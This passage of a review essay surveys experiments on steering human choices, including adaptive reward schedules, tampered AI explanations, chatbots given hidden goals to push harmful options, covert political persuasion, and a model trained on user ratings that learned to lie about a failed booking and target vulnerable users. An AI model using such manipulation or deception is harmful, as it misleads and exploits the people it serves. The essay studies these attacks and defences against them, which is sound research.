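The schedule that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote by hand had the highest target share. The idea for it came from informal tests of their fixed schedules on colleagues. In the essay *Behind RaCaS*, the team recalls that people kept saying they thought they had figured out the logic, so the researchers decided to include a logic that people could find.

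In the first 11 trials, every second choice of the target earned a reward. Rewards then came less often, at every third choice, every fourth and, from trial 41 to trial 60, every fifth. After that they became more frequent again, ending at every third choice. If the person tried the other option, the sequence paused until they had gone back to the target for a while. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the schedule switched to an easier sequence.

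The pattern also showed where to put the other option's 25 rewards. The schedule placed them on trials when the target was due to give a reward, because someone following the pattern would expect that reward and pick the target. Any left over went into the last trials.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two slightly different versions, in which people chose the target option 70.4% and 69.2% of the time. Across both versions, 262 people chose the target 69.8% of the time on average, more than twice as often as the other option. They collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could expect from choosing at random.

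Some of that poor result is due to the schedule itself. When both options carried a reward on the same trial, a person could collect only one, so nobody could have collected all 50 rewards. But people who divided their choices most evenly, picking the target between 40% and 60% of the time, averaged 28 rewards, while everyone else on the same schedule averaged 24.6. A strong preference was therefore associated with lower earnings, although happening to find the other option's late rewards may also have led people to choose more evenly.

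It is harder to tell whether people liked the pattern or just chose the option that they saw rewarded more often. Based on the average figures, they found roughly 19 of the target's 25 rewards and 6 or 7 of the other option's, or about 27 rewards per 100 choices of the target and 22 per 100 choices of the other option. The rewards they found did favor the target, though the gap looks small for a preference of more than two to one. The session average probably understates the gap, since many of the other option's rewards appeared only in the last trials.

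Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that several explanations are still possible, including a feeling of control and a dislike of uncertainty. They propose asking people how much control they felt and whether they could reproduce the pattern, and comparing algorithms that differ in how regular the rewards are. The most direct comparison would change only the intervals, making them irregular while keeping the same number of rewards and the same hiding places.

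The competition's organisers, however, conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) that choice engineering was the most successful method in their task. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release on the paper, reports that the most effective schedule used CATIE, the model that combines exploration, inertia, trends and memories of similar situations. That schedule beat those built on Q-learning and on intuition.

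Both conclusions can be true because they concern different tracks. The CATIE schedule was the best fixed schedule, but the best adaptive one, the pattern-based program, beat it and every other fixed schedule. The press release doesn't mention the two tracks, so someone who reads only that would think no intuitive design had beaten the CATIE schedule.

Even within the static track, models may have only a small advantage over intuition. The pattern team also entered fixed schedules based on intuition, which put the target's rewards early and hid the other option's rewards on trials just after a payout, when people seldom switch. The best of these schedules reached roughly 64%, and *Behind RaCaS* reports that this was not significantly different from the winner's result. But the press release describes the CATIE schedule as significantly better than those based on intuition alone. The two sources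 may be making different comparisons, one between the best entries and the other between whole groups.

The dynamic track also does not show that intuition beats modelling when a program can adapt. An approach can do only as well as its entries in the competition. Outside the competition, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which relied entirely on a fitted model, did equally well in the same task.

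### How much adapting adds

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared two versions of their adaptive program with the best fixed schedule. One version was 3 to 8 percentage points better and the other 2 to 7 points better (95% confidence intervals). The midpoints are about 5 points, which puts the best fixed schedule near 65%. Judging by the degrees of freedom in their tests, about 600 people played the fixed schedule and 131 played each version of the adaptive program.

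| Schedule tested on people | Uses this person's choices | Based on | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed entry | No | CATIE model | About 65% |
| Pattern team's best fixed entry | No | Intuition | About 64% |
| Pattern-based program | Yes | Intuition | 69.8% |
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | Yes | Model fitted to people | 70% |

In this small set, it made little difference whether a schedule came from a model or from intuition, and the adaptive schedules did about 5 points better than the fixed ones. The gain in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations was similar, at six points. The feedback may not explain the whole gain, because the adaptive schedules also differed from the fixed ones in other ways. The pattern-based program added regular intervals along with the feedback, and some of its 5 points might have come from those intervals, which a fixed schedule can also have.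 The fourth schedule comes from a separate experiment with different volunteers.

A replay control, which psychologists call a yoked control, would separate the effect of adapting to a person from the effect of the reward schedule itself. The experimenter records every reward that the adaptive program assigned to one person, including those the person never saw, and gives a second person the same assignments on the same trials. The second person's choices determine which rewards they find, but not how the rewards are assigned. Both people therefore face the same intervals, early rewards and total of 25 rewards per option, but the program reacts only to the first person.

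If the program got 70% and the replays got 68%, nearly all of the effect would come from a sequence that works on people in general, which an adversary could have chosen beforehand. If the replays got only 58%, most of the effect would depend on watching the person.

An evaluator would also need to compare the program with the best fixed schedule. A replay contains reactions to somebody else's choices, such as a burst of target rewards when that person strayed. These reactions come at the wrong time for the second person and waste rewards that a well-designed fixed schedule would have used better. The difference between the program and its replays therefore measures how much the reactions contribute within that program. A threat model usually requires an estimate of how much an adversary loses if it can't observe the person, which is the difference between the program and the best fixed schedule.

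The experiment would be cheap. Target shares on the pattern-based schedule had a standard deviation of about 17 points. To detect a 5-point difference four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the experimenter needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 17² / 5² ≈ 180

people in each group. At the competition's rates of 40 cents plus a bonus of about 25 cents, 360 people would cost roughly $230 before the platform's fees.

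Replays can also hide the value of feedback when people are alike. In *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* (Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2024), 62 medical students treated virtual patients in a computer game. In each pair, one student received help that depended on how they had just played, and the other received the same help at the same points. The two groups did equally well, but the replayed help happened to suit its recipient in 64.9% of the scenarios.

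The researchers had paired students with similar experience of emergency care, which probably made such coincidences more common. For a test of an adversary, random pairs drawn from the whole population would be better. If the replays still do as well as the program, an adversary facing this population gains little from watching individuals, though this may not hold in a more varied population.

Replays are practical with human participants. In *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience*, people first chose which pieces of evidence to look at, and some then made decisions from an exact replay of their own earlier sequences. In informal interviews afterwards, none of them reported noticing the replay. But replaying an adversary's schedule to the same person requires caution, because someone who has spent 100 trials learning to prefer the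 target begins the second session with that preference.

The trust game might show a larger benefit from feedback. The selfish adversary repaid 75% when the investment was small. If the experimenter replayed that percentage to someone who had just invested all 20 units, it would cost the adversary 45 units instead of 9. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so their game shows that a closed-loop adversary can succeed, but not how much the feedback contributed.

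### Small stakes and large differences between people

People picked the target 70% of the time on average, but that average describes few individuals well. If everyone had a 70% chance of picking the target on each of 100 independent choices, their shares would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was nearly four times as large. If the shares followed a bell curve, about one person in eight would have picked the target less than half the time.

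Some of the spread comes from chance early in the session, since a person who happens to find the first rewards is more likely to stay and find others. Some of it probably existed before the session began. *Stability and robustness of idiosyncratic choice bias* (Lebovich, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) reports that individuals commonly prefer one response even when the feedback favours neither. A person who picks the target 65% of the time may therefore have been steered there from 50%, or may have started with that preference.

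Experimenters can keep such preferences from biasing the average result by choosing the target side at random for each person. A preference for the left then helps the adversary in half the cases and hurts it in the other half. Randomizing the target side doesn't help an evaluator who has to assess one particular person. The evaluator would need to measure that person's preference before the attack, using randomly placed rewards.

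Players in the reward task could earn at most 50 cents in bonuses, and on the pattern-based schedule, the bonuses of an even-handed player and the rest differed by only about 3 cents, so someone who suspected a trick had little reason to try to beat it. Larger stakes would make people pay more attention, which might protect them, but might also make each reward more persuasive. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

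The task also gave people no reason of their own to prefer either option. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their effect of 1.16 standard deviations with research on nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented. One meta-analysis they cite put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. The two figures aren't really comparable. A nudge towards a healthier lunch has to overcome long-standing tastes and habits, whereas people start with almost no preference between two squares. Averaging 100 choices per person also removes much of the random variation that would shrink a standardised effect in a study of single decisions.

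Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on what their approach can do, because they chose many of the program's settings arbitrarily and better ones may exist. That is reasonable for this task, but they also acknowledge that the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, so the figure is not a lower bound on the effect of a pattern in, say, a shopping app.

Mechanical Turk workers are also a particular group, used to short, repetitive tasks for small payments, and some click through as quickly as possible. In the reward task, a person who presses one button 100 times gets a target share of either 100% or 0%. Dezfouli and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis of the reward task and the trust game. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also kept everyone, and found that excluding people who chose one side more than 95% of the time did not significantly change their main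 results. The competition collected no information on age or sex, so its data can't show whether, for instance, older people are easier to steer.

### Consent and debriefing

An ethics committee at Australia's national science agency approved the work by Dezfouli and colleagues, and one at the Hebrew University approved the competition. Everyone agreed beforehand to take part. Participants in the competition did not know that an algorithm was placing the rewards to favour one option, or that both options carried the same number of rewards. Telling them would very likely have changed the result.

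Experimenters usually make up for such an omission by explaining afterwards what they did and why. Neither paper mentions such a debriefing in describing its methods. Only a few cents were at stake, so the harm from leaving people uninformed is slight, but some participants may have gone away believing they had worked out which option was better.

A debriefing would also have produced useful data. Before revealing anything, the experimenter could ask which option paid more often, which would show whether the schedule created a false belief or only a habit. Asking participants whether they had become suspicious would show whether those who had were harder to steer. After the explanation, the experimenter can offer to delete the person's data. Online workers can warn each other about a trick, so it makes sense to collect the answers right after each session and send the full explanation after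 the last one.

The trust game needs more care than the other tasks, because what investors believe about the trustee may affect both the ethics and the result. The paper doesn't report whether they thought they were playing against a person. If they did, the selfish adversary abused the trust people extend to each other, and some investors may have felt cheated by someone who did not exist. If they knew it was a program, the result is weaker evidence of how they would treat a human partner. The fair adversary also raises a question of consent, because it steered people towards an outcome they had not chosen, though many might have welcomed it.

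## Testing people in conversation and AI-assisted decisions

An adversary that gives advice or holds a conversation has a much harder search than the one in the trust game, because it can choose among countless sentences rather than five repayments. The person can also weigh what they read, so it is harder to tell whether someone who changes their mind has made an error.

### Altered explanations

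Some AI systems explain their advice by scoring how much each feature of a case contributed to it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether an adversary could steer people by changing these scores but not the advice.

Each participant made 15 yes-or-no judgments in one of four tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. Li and Yin first recorded the decisions of 272 people who saw ordinary explanations or randomly distorted ones. For each task, they then fitted a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the advice and the explanation. These stand-in models predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly.

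A gradient search then looked for the scores most likely to make the stand-in give the adversary's answer, with the constraint that they still add up in favour of the AI's advice. If the AI predicted a low income, for example, scores of −0.5 and +0.2 could become −0.9 and +0.8. The total would still be negative, but the evidence would look much more evenly balanced.

The altered explanations were meant to make people judge that men had high incomes and women low ones, and that Black defendants would reoffend and white ones would not. In the text tasks, they were similarly meant to favour one group over another. Li and Yin measured success by the gap in error rates between groups, such as the difference in how often people wrongly judged women and men to have high incomes. They compared 310 people who saw the altered explanations with 603 who saw standard ones.

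The gap in false positives was significantly wider in the income and reoffending tasks, and marginally wider in the toxicity task. In the bias task, the gap in false negatives was significantly wider. The attack had some effect in every task but not on every measure, which supports a weaker claim than Li and Yin's conclusion that such explanations "easily" influence people. The measures were also noisy, because each person's error rate was calculated from only about four cases.

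Another 276 people saw explanations that the same search had altered to lead them to the answer most likely to be correct. Their accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. This is a useful control, much like altering a photograph towards a different category. If altering the scores merely confused people, it should not have made this group more accurate.

People rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything wrong, but they didn't test whether the ratings were equivalent or ask participants directly whether someone had tampered with the explanations. Participants also had no way to check the scores against the AI system.

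This was an open-loop attack, since the explanations did not depend on the person's earlier decisions. It also needed little data. The toxicity model, for example, was based on about 630 decisions by 42 people, which a company that logs its users' decisions could collect very quickly.

### Attacks timed around trust

An adversary may instead want people to stop using a good adviser. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues asked 225 people to identify birds with the help of an image classifier that was 96% accurate. The researchers altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the classifier misidentified them. The classifier identified all of the last ten pictures correctly.

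Some participants saw the five errors on randomly chosen pictures, and others saw them on pictures the researchers predicted people would find easy, based on the answers of 179 other people. Errors on easy pictures made people agree with the classifier significantly less often in the last ten trials, but the effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation between people. The difference in reported trust was marginal, and it made no detectable difference whether the classifier's wrong answer was a random species or the least likely one.

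Every group saw five errors, so the experiment compares ways of timing an attack and can't show how much the attack itself reduced reliance. Lu and colleagues also designed a closed-loop version, which estimates a person's trust from the advice they accept and decides whether the benefit of the next attack outweighs the penalty for making it. It beat simpler rules when the penalty was moderate, but only against simulated people. In one of the two tests, the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the attacker fitted, which gave the attacker an advantage.

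Fan and colleagues simulated an adversary that needs people to keep trusting the AI it attacks. Suppose someone makes ten decisions by following an AI. The AI is normally wrong 20% of the time, and the person working alone is wrong 10% of the time. A successful attack on the last decision produces an average error rate of (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 28%. If the adversary instead attacks the first decision and the person then ignores the AI, the rate is (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 19%. Without any attack it would be 20%, so the early attack would slightly help the person, because they would stop following an AI that is less accurate than they are.

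In the simulations, two attacks did more damage than three or more. The best plan put one attack at the start and one at the end, with enough correct advice in between for trust to recover. These results follow from the rule Fan and colleagues assumed for how trust changes. Testing the plan on people would require measuring how fast trust falls after an error and how fast it returns.

### Assistants with a hidden goal

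An adversary acting as an adviser can recommend a bad option and argue for it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas about purchases or personal conflicts. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with one of three chatbots, and rated them again. The first chatbot was meant to help, the second had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of instruction plus a set of manipulation tactics from psychology.

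In the purchase dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden instruction, 59.6% with the added tactics, and 28.3% with the helpful chatbot. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the first and last figures, but the reported effect size matches 61.4% and 28.3%.) In the personal dilemmas, the shares were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Adding the tactics did not increase the share of harmful choices in either set of dilemmas.

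The difference of about 30 percentage points is large, but part of it comes from the good advice in the comparison group. In the purchase dilemmas, the helpful chatbot moved people to the best option in 31.7% of cases, compared with about 5% for the two manipulative chatbots. A group that discussed an unrelated subject would show how far the manipulative chatbots moved people from what they would have chosen anyway. A chatbot that openly promoted the same option would show whether hiding the goal mattered.

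Some of Sabour and colleagues' participants mentioned in their feedback that they suspected a hidden motive, though they weren't asked about it. In the purchase dilemmas, 13.2% did so after talking to the chatbot with the hidden instruction and 28.9% after talking to the one with added tactics. In the personal dilemmas, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. Others may have suspected one without mentioning it. Participants had no money at stake, so they had less reason to check the advice than a real shopper would.

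### Replies, personal data and optimisation

The term "personalised persuasion" is often used for three different things. A chatbot can reply to what someone has just written, it can use personal data such as age or political views, and its developer can optimise it on measurements of what has changed people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured all three in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a language model that tried to persuade them.

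| What the researchers added | Extra change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a fixed message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Personal data | 0.4 |
| Optimisation on measured opinion change, open models | 2.3 |
| The same optimisation, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |

The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message of 200 words, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. An open-loop adversary could therefore get about two thirds of the effect. Replying may add less than this comparison suggests, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and probably contained more material than the message. Researchers could check this by comparing the conversation with a fixed text of the same length that makes the same claims. The replay control that suits a reward schedule wouldn't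 work here, because answers to somebody else's questions would make no sense.

Personal data added little, even when the chatbot had the person's explanation of their opinion. To optimise the replies, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The study therefore tested a closed-loop adversary on real people, with the reward model as the stand-in model.

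The search made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. It helped the commercial models less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, because the search compared only replies written under the same instruction. Still, telling a model to use facts and evidence increased its persuasiveness about as much as the search did on open models.

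The search made the open models more persuasive but reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. False claims may be more a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it, because telling one model to invent information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive.

### The budget in words and minutes

A language model can produce far more claims in a conversation than a person can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points, while elite competitive debaters moved it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching.

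The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words after about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, so it doesn't show why more claims persuade. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person.

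A threat model's budget should therefore include length and speed, because an evaluator who tested only the restricted AI would have measured an effect about 30% smaller.

How long after the conversation the effect is measured matters even more. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a conversation on another subject, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence and talking to professional canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

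### Covert persuasion in everyday use

People in these experiments had agreed to the conversation, but a company trying to influence its users would have to wait for a suitable moment or create one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and studied 3,160 people who used it for everyday tasks. After four ordinary weeks, 1,422 of them spent eight weeks with a version that had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the topic only where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation.

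The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, held at the end with another group that had used the ordinary chatbot, moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The 21 points are not comparable with the 14 points in the debating experiment, because they count people who switched between supporting and not supporting the payment, while the 14 points measure average movement along a scale.

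People often did not encounter the covert arguments. The topic came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But low exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people who encountered the arguments because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The passages were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey.

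People who used the altered chatbot agreed slightly more, by 0.13 standard deviations, that it was trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. The open conversation raised the same kind of rating by 1.55 standard deviations. Covert persuasion was about a tenth as effective and about a twelfth as noticeable, so hiding the aim produced little extra persuasion for a given amount of suspicion. The comparison is rough because one rating covered weeks of use and the other a single conversation. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material.

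The chatbot replied to each person and had access to their original opinion, but its instruction stayed the same for all eight weeks. Velez and colleagues had tuned the instruction's wording so that the topic came up often and naturally, but they did not measure which version changed more minds. Their result is good evidence about a fixed covert instruction, but weaker evidence about an adversary that keeps improving its instruction.

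At this experiment's precision, such an adversary would need about 5,600 people to detect a difference of 0.034 standard deviations between two instructions four times out of five. A large platform could run that comparison many times, but one person's weekly answers would contain almost no usable signal.

### Loops that nobody designed as attacks

A company can also build such a search without wanting to manipulate anyone, by training a chatbot to earn good ratings from its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models, not people, played the users and gave the ratings.

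In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, when users rewarded this. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave appropriate answers to nearly everyone else.

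Averages can hide this kind of harm. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, an auditor who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often showed no increase after training. But Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users' descriptions, for example by implying that a user was gullible. Their simulation shows that a model can learn through ordinary training to identify such users when they exist and leave clues. It doesn't show how many real users are like that, or how clearly a chat history would reveal them.

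Williams and colleagues point out that developers of recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, have similar incentives. The control problem introduced earlier shows how such a system could come to change people's tastes. Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of news clips and 40% of angry clips, and each angry clip shown raises the chance of clicking on the next one by 2 percentage points, up to 80%. Over ten recommendations, news clips would get an average of 5 clicks and angry clips 4.9. Over 100, news clips would get 50 and angry clips about 76. A system that plans far enough ahead will choose the angry clips because they change the viewer, even if nobody told it to change anyone. To detect this in practice, researchers would have to measure preferences separately from clicks and compare them with those of a group whose recommendations the system did not optimise.

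Advice can also be one-sided without being optimised on users' reactions. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six language models 220 questions without agreed answers, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model pick a side, then had a scripted user who leaned towards one side or the other ask for help with the same question.

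Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4 for how strongly it favoured the side the tested model had picked. The average of the scores when the user agrees with that pick and when the user disagrees measures the pull of the model's own pick, and half the difference between them measures how far the model follows the user. For example, a model that scores +3 when the user agrees and −1 when the user disagrees has a pull of 1 and follows the user by 2. On public policy, three models mostly followed the user, one pushed its own side, and two usually declined to take a side.

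Across all topics, when the user presented the question as a hypothetical case, the models gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies if it conflicted with the model's own choice, and in 16% if it matched. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not present the criticism as its own view. In two of the three models whose internal workings the researchers could access, altering the internal signal of disagreement reversed the direction of the advice.

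No people read these replies, so the experiment measured the replies themselves but not their effect on people. The experiment on basic income doesn't settle that effect either, because although someone who asks for advice pays attention to the answer, as in the open conversation, the adviser doesn't say that it is trying to persuade them.

### Persuasion and error

Few of these experiments include both parts of an adversarial example: a search for an input that works and a standard for judging the response wrong.

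| Experiment | Who responded | Adapts to this person | Search using measured or simulated responses | Standard of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin | People | No | Yes | Correct answers, compared between groups |
| Lu and colleagues, timing | People | No | Partly, from a pilot study | Rejecting accurate advice |
| Lu and colleagues, adaptive attack | Simulated people | Yes | Yes | Rejecting the AI's advice |
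| Fan and colleagues | Simulated people | No | Yes | Correct answers |
| Sabour and colleagues | People | Yes | No | Options defined as harmful |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reward model | People | Yes | Yes | None |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | People | Yes | No | None |
| Velez and colleagues | People | Yes | No | None |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated people | Yes | Yes | False or harmful replies |
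| Pradhan and colleagues | Nobody | Follows a scripted leaning | No | None |

The altered explanations come closest to an adversarial example for people, because Li and Yin used a stand-in model and a gradient search, the altered scores misrepresented how the AI had reached its advice, and the decisions had correct answers. The chatbot with the reward model did use a closed-loop search, but a changed opinion on a political question is not in itself an error.

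Someone who changes their mind after hearing a relevant fact may be responding as they should. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values, which fits this interpretation. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). People who can't check a claim may still reason sensibly from it, as players in the reward task could from the payoffs they saw.

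True claims can also mislead if an adversary selects them. Suppose there are 40 sound points on each side of a question, and a chatbot presents 37 from one side. Someone who knew how it chose them would learn that this side has many good arguments, but almost nothing about which side has more. It would be a mistake to treat the 37 points as a fair sample. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation made supporters of basic income less favourable to it and opponents more favourable, so the direction of the change depended on the instruction. Participants recognised the attempt to persuade them and changed their opinions anyway.

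This suggests a way to measure error on questions without a correct answer. Experimenters could have one group hold a one-sided conversation and show another group the best claims from both sides, with both groups seeing the same number of claims. The difference between the groups' final opinions would measure how far the selection of claims had moved people from the view they would form on balanced evidence. None of these experiments included a group that saw balanced evidence.

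## Protecting the decision-maker and checking that protection works

Most defences for machine-learning models have a rough human counterpart. Training a network on attacks is like showing people examples of manipulation, and combining its answers to many noisy copies of an input is like asking several doctors to look at the same scan. Other defences try to detect attacks or restrict what an attacker can do. Many of the machine defences were much weaker than their inventors thought, and the mistake that led inventors to overestimate them is easy to repeat with people.

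### Attacks designed for the defence

It is a mistake to test a new defence only with attacks that ignore it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, instead designed attacks for particular defences, a method known as adaptive evaluation. They examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had accepted that year. In seven of them, the gradients were missing, wrong or random, which stopped the usual search from finding adversarial images even though the images still existed. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training held up better, and one network trained this way still classified 47% of altered photographs correctly.

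*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in language models. Tailored attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a weak test that also make sense for tests on people. For example, an attack with an unlimited budget should succeed almost every time. In the reward task, an experimenter could check this by rewarding every choice of A and no choice of B. If protected participants still pick A only 60% of the time, they probably aren't paying attention to the rewards, and their resistance to subtler schedules is little evidence that the protection works. Passing such checks doesn't prove that a test is good, though. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a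 False Sense of Security*, point out that the list does not catch every defence that merely hides its gradients.

A learner's defence can also fail against a new kind of attacker. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) trained neural networks to choose among five options over 500 rounds while an attacker altered some of the rewards. One network had trained only against open-loop attackers, which change each option's rewards by a fixed amount. Its regret (its shortfall from always picking the best option) was 14.1 against an attacker of this kind and 44.6 against a closed-loop attacker. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

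Both attackers could alter about 10% of the rewards and were penalized if the average changes to the five options had a combined size above 3. Spread evenly, this limit allows a change of about 1.3 per option, which is large when the true averages lie between 0 and 1. A network trained against closed-loop attackers had a regret of 21.5 against them and 19.6 against open-loop attackers.

It is hard to find a protection for people that anyone has tested against an attack designed to beat it. Researchers typically warn or train some people, expose everyone to the same kind of persuasion, and compare the groups. A stricter test would fit a new stand-in model to people who have had the warning, use it to design a new attack, and try the original and new attacks on new volunteers. The target shares below are invented.

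| Attack | People without the warning | People with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Built for people without the warning | 70% | 55% |
| Rebuilt for people with the warning | 60% | 66% |

An adversary would use the more effective attack against each group, so the warning would lower the target share by only 4 percentage points, from 70% to 66%, rather than the 15 points in the top row. If target shares vary as much as they did in the competition described earlier, an experimenter would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference.

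### Inoculation, warnings and practice

Adversarial training usually worsens performance when there is no attack. When nobody altered the rewards, the network trained against closed-loop attackers had a regret of 16.7, though this estimate is imprecise, compared with 12.1 for a network without adversarial training. People who learn to expect manipulation may similarly reject good information.

Psychologists measure discernment, the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims, because a course can make people more suspicious without making them better judges. Suppose people rate true claims at 5 and false ones at 4 on a seven-point scale. A course that lowers only the ratings of false claims, to 3.5, improves their judgment and widens the gap from 1 to 1.5. A course that lowers both ratings by half a point leaves the gap at 1, since people have only become more suspicious. A study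 that used only false claims would find the same half-point drop for both courses.

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. People who meet a weakened form of a persuasive argument are supposed to build defences against stronger ones. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports that a 2010 meta-analysis found that the resistance extends to arguments the treatment didn't cover. It also describes a later field experiment that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about manipulation techniques.

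Training on weakened attacks can help machines resist stronger ones. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained one network against attackers with a budget of 1 and tested it against attackers with a budget of 3, who altered 40% of the rewards. Its regret was 28.5, compared with 63.5 for an untrained network and about 24 for one trained on full-strength attacks.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves discernment, the ability to tell true from false. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. It also cites five studies in which lessons on emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but improved discernment only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement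 without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reanalysis of inoculation games in which players became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

Guo and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 749 Americans. Some participants read about 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, practised spotting them, and read a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. All participants rated how much they believed 20 claims about recent events on a seven-point scale. This briefing widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics and 0.04 for familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was almost identical with and without the briefing, so in this experiment it did not make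 people more suspicious of true claims.

The reminder may matter more than it seems. When Guo and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the same material without the reminder, the model's gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 points because its belief ratings for true claims fell. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. People didn't react that way, but the result shows how knowledge of manipulation can lead to general suspicion.

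Warnings about AI persuaders have had larger effects. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, the warning cut the change in political attitudes after a conversation by 48%, a pooled reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

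The chatbots in these experiments always tried to persuade, so the results don't show whether the warning also makes people reject good advice from an honest chatbot. Participants' general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. That is reassuring, but someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument from the chatbot they are talking to. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the effect on beneficial persuasion needs testing.

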